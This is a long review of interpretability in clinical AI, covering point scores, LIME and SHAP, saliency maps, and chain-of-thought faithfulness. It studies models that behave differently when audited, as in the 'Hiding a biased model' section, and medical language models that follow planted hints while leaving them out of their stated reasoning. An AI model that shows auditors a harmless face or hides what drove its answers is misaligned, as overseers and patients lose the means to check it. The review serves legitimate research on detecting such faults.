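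In the 2017 study, a regression with no limit on its size used 21 facts and reached an AUROC of 0.837, 0.018 higher than 2HELPS2B. Under the same limits as RiskSLIM, conventional regression ranked patients about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.821, but its average calibration error was 8.9%, against 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. The 21-fact model was still a regression, so the comparison gives little evidence of how a neural network would have done. 2HELPS2B is also simple partly because a specialist does the hardest work, recognising the patterns in the EEG, before the points are added up.

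### What happened when hospitals used it

Brandon Westover, a neurologist who helped develop the score, estimated in Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025) that at least 90% of hospitals with EEG in intensive care would use it. According to Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, the developers also reported that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6% in the first year at two hospitals, saving $6.1 million. The hospitals could monitor nearly three times as many people with the same equipment.

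Results elsewhere have been more modest. Whalen, Aseem and colleagues (2022), in *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, studied 235 patients at the University of North Carolina before and after doctors began discussing the score each day. Monitoring became shorter, and doctors found seizures as often as before in patients with low or moderate scores, but found markedly fewer in high-risk patients. The study had too few high-risk patients to tell whether shorter monitoring had missed seizures or the drop was due to chance. Clio Rubinos, one of the investigators, later told VJNeurology that the score had reduced monitoring of low-risk patients without compromising detection, a claim that does not cover high-risk patients.

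In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added the score to EEG reports at three hospital campuses in Texas. Monitoring of patients with two points or fewer fell by 22.5%. Doctors followed the advice only loosely, and patients with no points were still monitored for 16.4 hours on average instead of the advised one hour. None of the 101 patients with two points or fewer had a seizure, although about 17 would have had one at the score's predicted rates. Perhaps these patients, many of them on general wards, were at lower risk than those in the original study, or perhaps shorter monitoring missed some seizures. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a published risk table will be accurate for its own patients.

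All of these are before-and-after comparisons of hours, costs and detected seizures. They show that staff will use a simple score and that it can free up equipment. They don't measure deaths or brain damage, although both Duke articles credit the score with saving lives.

### Why an accurate readable model often exists

Rudin offers an explanation for why such simple models can do so well. For a given dataset, let L(f) be the error of a model f, and let f* be the most accurate model anyone has found. The Rashomon set consists of every model for which

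L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Because data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, simple functions can probably approximate some of them, so the set probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin's evidence is that quite different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, often score about the same on the same data.

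For example, Liu and colleagues used mammography records from patients who had all had a biopsy to produce scores that estimate the chance that a breast lesion is cancerous. Two of these scores give 4 points for an irregular shape, −5 for a well-defined edge, 2 for a spiky edge and 3 for an age of 60 or more. The first also subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the second adds 1 point for an age of 45 or more. Their AUROCs on test patients are nearly identical, at 0.853 and 0.859. Yet for a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion whose edge is neither well defined nor spiky, the first gives a risk of 23% and the second gives 35%.

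This choice is useful because doctors can pick the model that makes more medical sense. It also reduces the problem with comparing pneumonia models on past records. If doctors remove the asthma effect from a model, it may fit those records slightly worse but still be in the Rashomon set. However, the two mammography scores can't both be right about the woman of 50, and their overall accuracy doesn't show which one is.

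The argument depends on the set being large, which Rudin suspects is common but doesn't claim is universal. With more data, researchers can tell apart models that once looked equally good. If the outcome depends on many facts acting together, every simple model may fall outside the set. Even when a good readable model exists, finding it may take too long, as the RiskSLIM timeouts show. Someone also has to choose ε, and a loss of accuracy that is trivial for scheduling follow-up calls may be unacceptable for detecting sepsis.

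The argument is weakest when each input means nothing on its own. A short formula based on the brightness of single pixels would be inaccurate, and a radiologist would learn nothing from it.

### Records in tables

On tables of named facts, comparisons mostly show little or no difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes. Nori and colleagues compared two readable models, the explainable boosting machine and logistic regression, with three black boxes made of many decision trees, all on default settings. On 303 heart disease records, the boosting machine had an AUROC of 0.916, logistic regression 0.895, and the best black box, a random forest, 0.890. On 569 breast cancer records, every method scored at least 0.992. These datasets are too small to establish a ranking, but the results give no sign that readable models are less accurate. On 284,807 credit card transactions,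 the boosting machine scored 0.975, slightly below the best black box's 0.981.

Other comparisons favour the black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, which means the black box would correctly rank 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of cases, where one case has the outcome and the other does not. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a partly readable neural network that beat fully readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, so those models had missed some of the predictive information in the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but weaker where the outcome depends on interactions among many variables.

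Accuracy also depends on which readable method is used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting a quantity, such as length of stay, the highest-ranked methods were explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The rankings were much less predictable for sorting cases into categories, as a sepsis or seizure score does. A developer who buys a black box because one readable model was less accurate may have tried the wrong readable model. Trying several takes time, and methods designed to keep models very small were significantly slower to train in the study.

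Rudin also objects to comparing methods on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of method. The same could easily happen with hospital records, such as the pneumonia data with their false zeros for heart rate.

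### Scans and brain recordings

One of the two main ways to make an image model more readable is to build a concept model. It uses a neural network to detect findings that doctors have names for, then works out the diagnosis from those findings alone. For a knee X-ray, the findings might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the last step could be as simple as a point score. If the network detects a spur that isn't there, the radiologist can delete it and see the diagnosis change. But experts have to label the findings in the training images, and the model loses accuracy if a useful finding is missing from the list.

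A prototype model compares a new image with examples it has stored from training. In Rudin's illustration, a network identifies a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those in stored photographs of that species. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from, though they are harder to train.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to recognizing EEG patterns, which a specialist has to do when using 2HELPS2B. The paper's network sorts 50-second recordings into six classes: seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. It measures how closely a new recording resembles each stored one, multiplies that similarity by the stored recording's weight for a class, and adds up the results. In one published example,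 a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430 contribute 0.392 to the total. The doctor can look at the stored recording and decide whether it really is like the new one.

Barnett and colleagues trained and tested the network on recordings from 2,711 patients. Its AUROC matched the leading black box's on one class and was 0.01 to 0.03 higher on the other five. For seizures, the network scored 0.87 and the black box 0.86. At a second hospital, the average AUROC across classes fell from 0.91 to 0.85. The answers counted as correct were majority votes among experts, and any two experts agreed only 52% of the time on average, so a small lead in AUROC is weak evidence of better accuracy.

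The first stage of the readable network, which turns a recording into 1,275 numbers, also started with weights from the black box that the network later outperformed. That stage is still unreadable. A doctor can see that the network rates two recordings as similar, but has to guess whether the rating is based on the height of the waves, their spacing or something else. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Only the network's final steps meet the strict definition of an interpretable model.

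These results show that adding a readable last stage needn't reduce accuracy, but not that a fully readable model can be about as accurate as a black box on raw recordings. Results from bird photographs and EEGs also may not hold for CT scans, where a small bleed may occupy very little of the image.

### Free text and foundation models

A readable model can handle a narrow task with text by counting chosen phrases in a doctor's notes, such as "short of breath", and giving each one a weight. But this method easily makes mistakes, because "no sign of infection" and "signs of infection" share most of their words but mean opposite things. A language model handles such differences far better, and it can also answer a question or summarise a chart, which no additive model or point score can do. Chatbots that answer doctors' typed questions are now a clear example of a high-stakes application that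 requires a complete black box, though Rudin had not yet encountered such an application in 2018.

These chatbots run on foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied datasets before adapting them to particular tasks. MedGemma is a medical example that takes both text and images. Other foundation models learn from the sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in health records, and a single one can predict many outcomes. No readable model has that range. A hospital that wants only one prediction, such as the risk of readmission, can test the foundation model against a boosting machine on its own patients' data. If the two perform equally well, Rudin's rule applies as it would to any other black box.

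Some researchers are trying to get readable results from foundation models for tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 system that takes a table of past cases and produces the curves of an additive model in a single step. People can inspect the curves and use them without the network, although nobody can follow how the network chose them. Other methods link each prediction to similar past cases, which a doctor can compare with the patient.

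With text, a language model could similarly pull named findings out of a patient's notes and pass them to a point score. How the model extracted the findings would remain opaque, but a nurse could check each one against the original sentence before anyone relied on the total.

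## Do explanations of a black-box model show what it really does?

Hospitals that use a black box for scans or free text can often get a post-hoc explanation of each result. A risk score may come with a ranked list of facts about the patient, an X-ray result with a coloured map of the lungs, and a chatbot's answer with several paragraphs of reasoning. A doctor can judge whether the explanation makes medical sense, but not whether it is faithful to what the model computed. Researchers test faithfulness by altering the model or its input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. Several popular methods have failed these tests, but explanations have also helped researchers find serious faults in models that seemed accurate.

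### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one result at a time and needs only the model's outputs. Suppose a black box puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 40%. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with altered values, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe this as finding the simple model g that minimises

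sum over copies x′ of [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′), plus Ω(g),

where f is the black box, π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble the real patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty for each fact that g uses. The weights in g are the explanation. They describe the black box only near this patient, and only as well as a weighted sum can.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts about the patient, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's risk and a typical one. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has the patient's true values for the facts in set S and typical values for the rest. If there are M facts, the Shapley value of fact i is

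φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The last bracket is the change in the output when fact i joins the facts in S. The factor before it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those facts come before i. With two facts there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)].

The table applies this to two invented sepsis models and a patient with a fast heart rate and low blood pressure.

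| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with typical values for both | 5% | 5% |
| Risk with the patient's heart rate only | 10% | 20% |
| Risk with the patient's blood pressure only | 15% | 25% |
| Risk with both | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value of heart rate | 15 points | 15 points |
| Shapley value of blood pressure | 20 points | 20 points |

For heart rate in model A, the sum is ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 15) = 15. The two values always add up to the gap between the patient's risk and the typical risk, here 35 points.

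The two explanations are identical, even though model B adds up two separate effects, while most of the risk in model A appears only when both signs are present. If the patient's blood pressure were typical, model A would give a risk of 10% and model B would give 20%. A doctor could not tell from the Shapley values which model the hospital was using.

Thirty facts form more than a billion possible sets, so a common version, kernel SHAP, samples some of them and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does.

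### Hiding a biased model

Both methods feed the black box made-up records, some of which describe patients who couldn't exist, such as a newborn with an 80-year-old's medical history. Slack and colleagues realised that a dishonest developer could exploit this when selling a biased model to a regulator who can query the model but can't look inside it.

The developer first trains a random forest to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would make. The finished product uses the biased model for real records and a harmless one for altered copies. When a regulator runs LIME or SHAP on the product, the resulting explanation mostly describes the harmless model.

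They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, crime figures for 1,994 communities, and data on 1,000 loan applicants. The biased model decided by race alone in the first two cases and by gender alone in the third. When the harmless model used one irrelevant fact, LIME ranked that fact first for every test record in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. With one irrelevant fact, the trick removed race or gender from first place for 84% of defendants, all communities and 85% of loan applicants. With two, it worked on SHAP for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities, because Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them across several facts.

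The disguised models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original biased models on all test records, but those built to fool SHAP did so on only 75% to 91%. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

A regulator with real records could have caught this developer without any explanation method by comparing the product's decisions by race, because the product had to stay biased on real people to serve its purpose. The experiment still matters for honest developers, because a black box may behave oddly on patients who could not exist, even if nobody intended it to. Explanations from LIME and SHAP would then partly describe behaviour that no real patient will encounter.

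### Heat maps of scans

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the model's score S would change if a pixel x became slightly brighter. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer, where each value covers a patch of the image, so its maps are blurry. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives much sharper maps.

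In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They took a network that recognised everyday objects and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys all the network's learning, so a faithful map should become unrecognisable. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same and still outlined the bird in a photograph. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures.

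In another test, researchers shuffled the labels before training, so that a network could only memorise its training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned the digit's shape. A hospital that judged such explanations by eye could approve a network that had only memorised its training data.

Later work narrowed these findings. Integrated gradients had given mixed results. The outline of the bird remained, but the signs, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, became random. Much of that outline appears because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradients responded to random weights. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites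 a finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the result of the check depends on the data, so it can't be the only basis for choosing a method. A map that fails the check is useless for finding faults in a model, though passing doesn't prove that a map is correct.

Researchers haven't settled on a better measure. One candidate keeps only the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and checks how far the model's prediction recovers. On chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found that Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this measure, worse than the 0.683 for randomly chosen pixels. A variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. But the paper advises caution about the measure, because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused and did better on a related measure.

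### Do the maps find the disease?

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lung, to provide the reference answer. Other radiologists outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely human experts agree. The study counted only images where the network had correctly detected the finding.

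Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was still about a quarter lower on average than that of the second group of radiologists. On an easier test, whether the hottest point of the map fell anywhere inside the outline, it did 29% worse. It had most trouble with findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists', but it did better than they did on two of the ten findings.

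The network was excellent at detecting devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the map's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that either the map or the network could be at fault. If the network recognised these patients by something other than the device, a map that pointed elsewhere would be faithful to the network and would be a warning about it. The comparison therefore measures how well a map locates the disease, which is what a radiologist would want, but not how accurately it shows what the model relied on.

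### The case against explanations, and the reply

In 2021 two groups of critics argued that medicine should stop relying on such methods. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam point out that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature there mattered. A bright patch on the lung might reflect pneumonia or the way the film was exposed. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to choose the explanation that makes medical sense. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods can justify decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough testing instead, including on data from other hospitals.

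In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues, like Durán and Jongsma, distrust using a second algorithm to explain a black box, because the explanation may be plausible without being the actual basis for the result. They argue that regulators should ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as clinical trials, rather than explanations. The objection to using a second algorithm applies fully to LIME and kernel SHAP. It applies less to gradients, which are computed from the network's own weights, though gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes to the image.

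Defenders reply that explanations are useful for debugging. A developer can test an explanation by experiment, so a misleading one wastes some time but does no harm. A doctor with a patient waiting can't run that experiment. The critics' case against explanations at the bedside is therefore compatible with using them in development. Whether explanations help doctors anyway is a separate question that needs to be settled by trials.

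The two sides disagree about whether testing alone is enough. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, argue that a model can rely on a shortcut, a feature unrelated to the disease, and still do well at a new hospital where the same shortcut works. If hospitals everywhere X-rayed their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that recognised the machine's images would pass tests at all of them.

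### The COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported that their neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, so developers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis. Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets and nothing about disease.

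DeGrave and colleagues built a network typical of the published ones and, as Physics World reports, varied it slightly to produce hundreds of models to audit. The models performed worse on X-rays from new sources. To find out why, the team used saliency maps and a generative model that altered images to look more or less like COVID-19 cases. These pointed to text markers on the films and to how patients were positioned, both of which differed between collections.

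The drop in performance had already shown that something was wrong. The explanations helped identify the cause, and so what developers would need to change in their data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients. Their results support requiring someone to look for shortcuts, but saliency maps aren't the only way to do that.

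*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, looked for shortcuts in the data without explaining any diagnostic model. It trained networks, called "detectives", to detect particular image properties, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether they could separate positive from negative cases. They could in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method is more systematic, but it finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to build a detective for.

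### Changing the image until the diagnosis changes

DeGrave later worked with dermatologists to audit five classifiers that tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Their method addresses the complaint that heat maps show only which parts of an image a model used. A generative model redrew a photograph of a skin lesion so that the classifier changed its answer, while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. The dermatologists compared the versions and described the differences. If the lesion was darker in the version classified as melanoma, darkness probably counted towards that diagnosis.

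According to the abstract reproduced in Stanford DBDS's *Roxana Daneshjou lands cover of Nature Biomedical Engineering*, the classifiers used some features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. They also used the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, told Stanford HAI that doctors and developers need to understand a classifier's reasoning as well as possible before it is used. The institute's account adds that exposing such problems gives developers a chance to correct them.

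This is better evidence than a heat map because each altered image tests the classifier and shows that its answer changes when the picture does. But the generative model may alter several things at once, so it remains uncertain which change mattered and whether the picture still looks like a real patient's. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, experts couldn't tell generated colour photographs of the retina from real ones, but they could identify generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes MoPaDi, a tool that extends the approach to cancer tissue.

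### When a language model gives its reasons

Many language models explain their own answers by writing out a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that leads up to the answer and often reads like a good doctor's reasoning. The simplest way to test whether the explanation is faithful is to add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. Adding a hint that named a wrong option as correct lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A patient reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen medical reasons for an answer the model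 had changed because of the hint.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They had each model quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, deleted one quoted part at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the stated steps were often not the real basis for it. But exam questions contain overlapping clues, so a model that reasons soundly should often give the same diagnosis with one clue missing. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

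In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited the clinical content of questions given to 14 models. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, for example, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer as before. In 72.9% of cases across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit. The rate ranged from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B.

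That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model was usually right not to change it. A faithful explanation could also leave out a detail that made no difference. The mountain sickness example is more troubling because the reasoning misstated the question. Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the reasoning text didn't lower accuracy, but the model could still see the original question and may have solved it again. The readable models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

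### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Many newer models produce a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response for the user. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the two on 8,627 questions in three models: a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, whose full trace OpenAI withholds. They added misleading context to each question, either a false clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare statement that the wrong answer was correct.

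The bare statement was more persuasive than the false claim. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after the statement and 21% after the false claim. The small DeepSeek model did so 73% and 63% of the time.

In a subset of 1,153 questions, the reasoning traces of the two open models mentioned the planted sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. The responses mentioned it much less often, especially when it was the bare statement. That statement went unmentioned in 73% of the DeepSeek model's responses, 87% of GPT-5.4's and 93% of gpt-oss-120b's. GPT-5.4 had adopted the wrong answer in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the bare statement.

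This matters because medical records contain errors. Doctors copy notes forward, and a mistaken diagnosis can end up looking like established history. A hospital that wants to catch a model following such an error would do better with the full trace than with the response alone. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model look for signs that something other than the clinical evidence had swayed an answer. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean cases, it caught 78% of the swayed answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% from any model's responses. They had told it what to look for, using patterns they had found in the same data, so it may do worse on new cases. Without that guidance, it caught 46% from the same traces and at most 18% from responses.

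Some traces followed the planted sentence without mentioning it. The researchers took 40 of these from the DeepSeek model and cut each one off at various points. They then gave the model the original question, with the planted sentence removed, along with the opening part of the trace, and let it finish. The wrong answer became more likely as more of the trace was included. The text therefore carried the planted sentence's misleading influence without mentioning it, so a reader could see every step the model had written and still miss where the error came from.

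Researchers disagree about whether to call such reasoning unfaithful. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one side's view. Others, whom Linzmayer and Elhadad cite, hold that reasoning can be faithful without naming everything that influenced it. Under either definition, doctors in a hospital can't rely on the explanation to reveal a bad influence.

### Looking inside medical models

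Researchers with access to a model's internals can bypass its stated reasons. The intermediate values in a neural network are hard to read because each one takes part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these values as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once:

features = σ(W₁x + b₁), and reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂.

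Here x is the model's internal values, the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ sets most features to zero. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to x. Researchers then look at the cases that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it, for example "pacemaker".

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They turned 4,096 internal values into 16,384 features and had GPT-4o suggest a description of each. They then tested whether a language model could use each description to predict which new cases would activate the feature. Descriptions of only 288 features (1.8%) passed a demanding threshold, and 46% did no better than guessing. The clear features included ones for chest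 tubes and for a hardened or twisted aorta. Strengthening or suppressing a feature sometimes changed the report as intended, but could also have unintended effects or none.

Results from image models are more encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features recovered 87.8% of a model's performance on later tasks. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that the features of MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, were easier to interpret than its raw values. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders on a small version of MedGemma to study why rewording a question changes its answers.

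The clearest case of a model's internals revealing something its explanations left out is in Ahsan and Wallace (2025), *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*. In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, they found an internal feature that responded to the words "African American" in hospital notes, but also to cocaine use and, in some notes, incarceration. They artificially strengthened this feature while the model assessed whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients rated at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, yet none of the explanations gave race as a reason. Strengthening the feature may have changed more than the patient's apparent race, since it also responds to incarceration, but either way the explanations omitted the cause.

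Names for features can also mislead. A public database described one Gemma-2 feature as relating to vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves. Finding a feature also doesn't mean that removing it will fix the model. In realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to give a patient pain relief, switching off the race-related features changed the model's preference between yes and no by less than 3%. Instructing the model to make no assumptions based on race reduced the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tasks, but reversed it in the fifth.

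## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

Supporters of bedside explanations expect clinicians who see why a model gave its answer to follow good advice and reject bad advice. US regulators rely on a similar idea when they ask that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation. Even a faithful explanation can fail, because the clinician still has to read it, understand it and act on it.

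Clinicians can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and automation bias is the tendency to do this when the advice comes from a machine. Under-reliance means overruling correct advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which under-reliance was the more common and more serious failure. If a model is right in a share a of cases, then

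clinician's accuracy = a × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the model is wrong).

An explanation that only makes clinicians more likely to follow a model's advice improves their accuracy when the advice is right and reduces it when the advice is wrong. With a good model, their overall accuracy still rises, even though they are no better at catching mistakes. Experiments therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

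### A deliberately biased model

The most direct test is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

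Each clinician was offered nine cases. Two had no AI input, and clinicians' baseline accuracy on these was 73.0%. Six included a model's ratings of the three diagnoses, half from a standard model and half from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The ninth included advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians also received heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only its ratings.

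| | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, ratings only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, ratings only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted bone, which is less dense in old people, instead of the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one such X-ray. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

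With the biased models, clinicians who had heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those without. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out that heat maps help against bias. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the accuracy loss caused by the biased models.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone may conclude that the map is imprecise, as such maps often are. In Saporta and colleagues' chest X-ray study, the hottest point of the best maps usually missed pacemakers and tubes that the network had correctly detected. Doctors who are used to such maps therefore have some reason to ignore a highlight in the wrong place.

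### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Explanations did better in a study of melanoma, where they named features that dermatologists already look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to each tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs. In the first round, they saw the photographs with only the classifier's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same photographs and diagnoses, but also a written reason and the relevant part of the lesion marked. The classifier had learned to give these reasons from images annotated by dermatologists.

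Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the photographs again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because studies suggest that doctors remember radiologic images poorly, but a group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown whether they are right.

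The dermatologists also disagreed with the classifier less often in the second round, in 95 of 753 readings compared with 109 in the first, so some of the improvement may have come from following a mostly accurate classifier more often. The researchers also tracked eye movements, which did not differ significantly between the two rounds when the classifier was wrong. An earlier study from the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations increased confidence and trust but did not significantly increase accuracy. That study showed every reason the classifier produced, including low-confidence ones.

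### More persuasive, right or wrong

A larger dermatology study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice separately. In it, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or mole. For each participant, the model was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by the language model GPT-4V. Without AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time.

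| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The language model's explanations had the best overall results only because the model was right in 10 of the 12 cases. On these figures, they would do worse than a prediction with no explanation if the model were right less than about 58% of the time.

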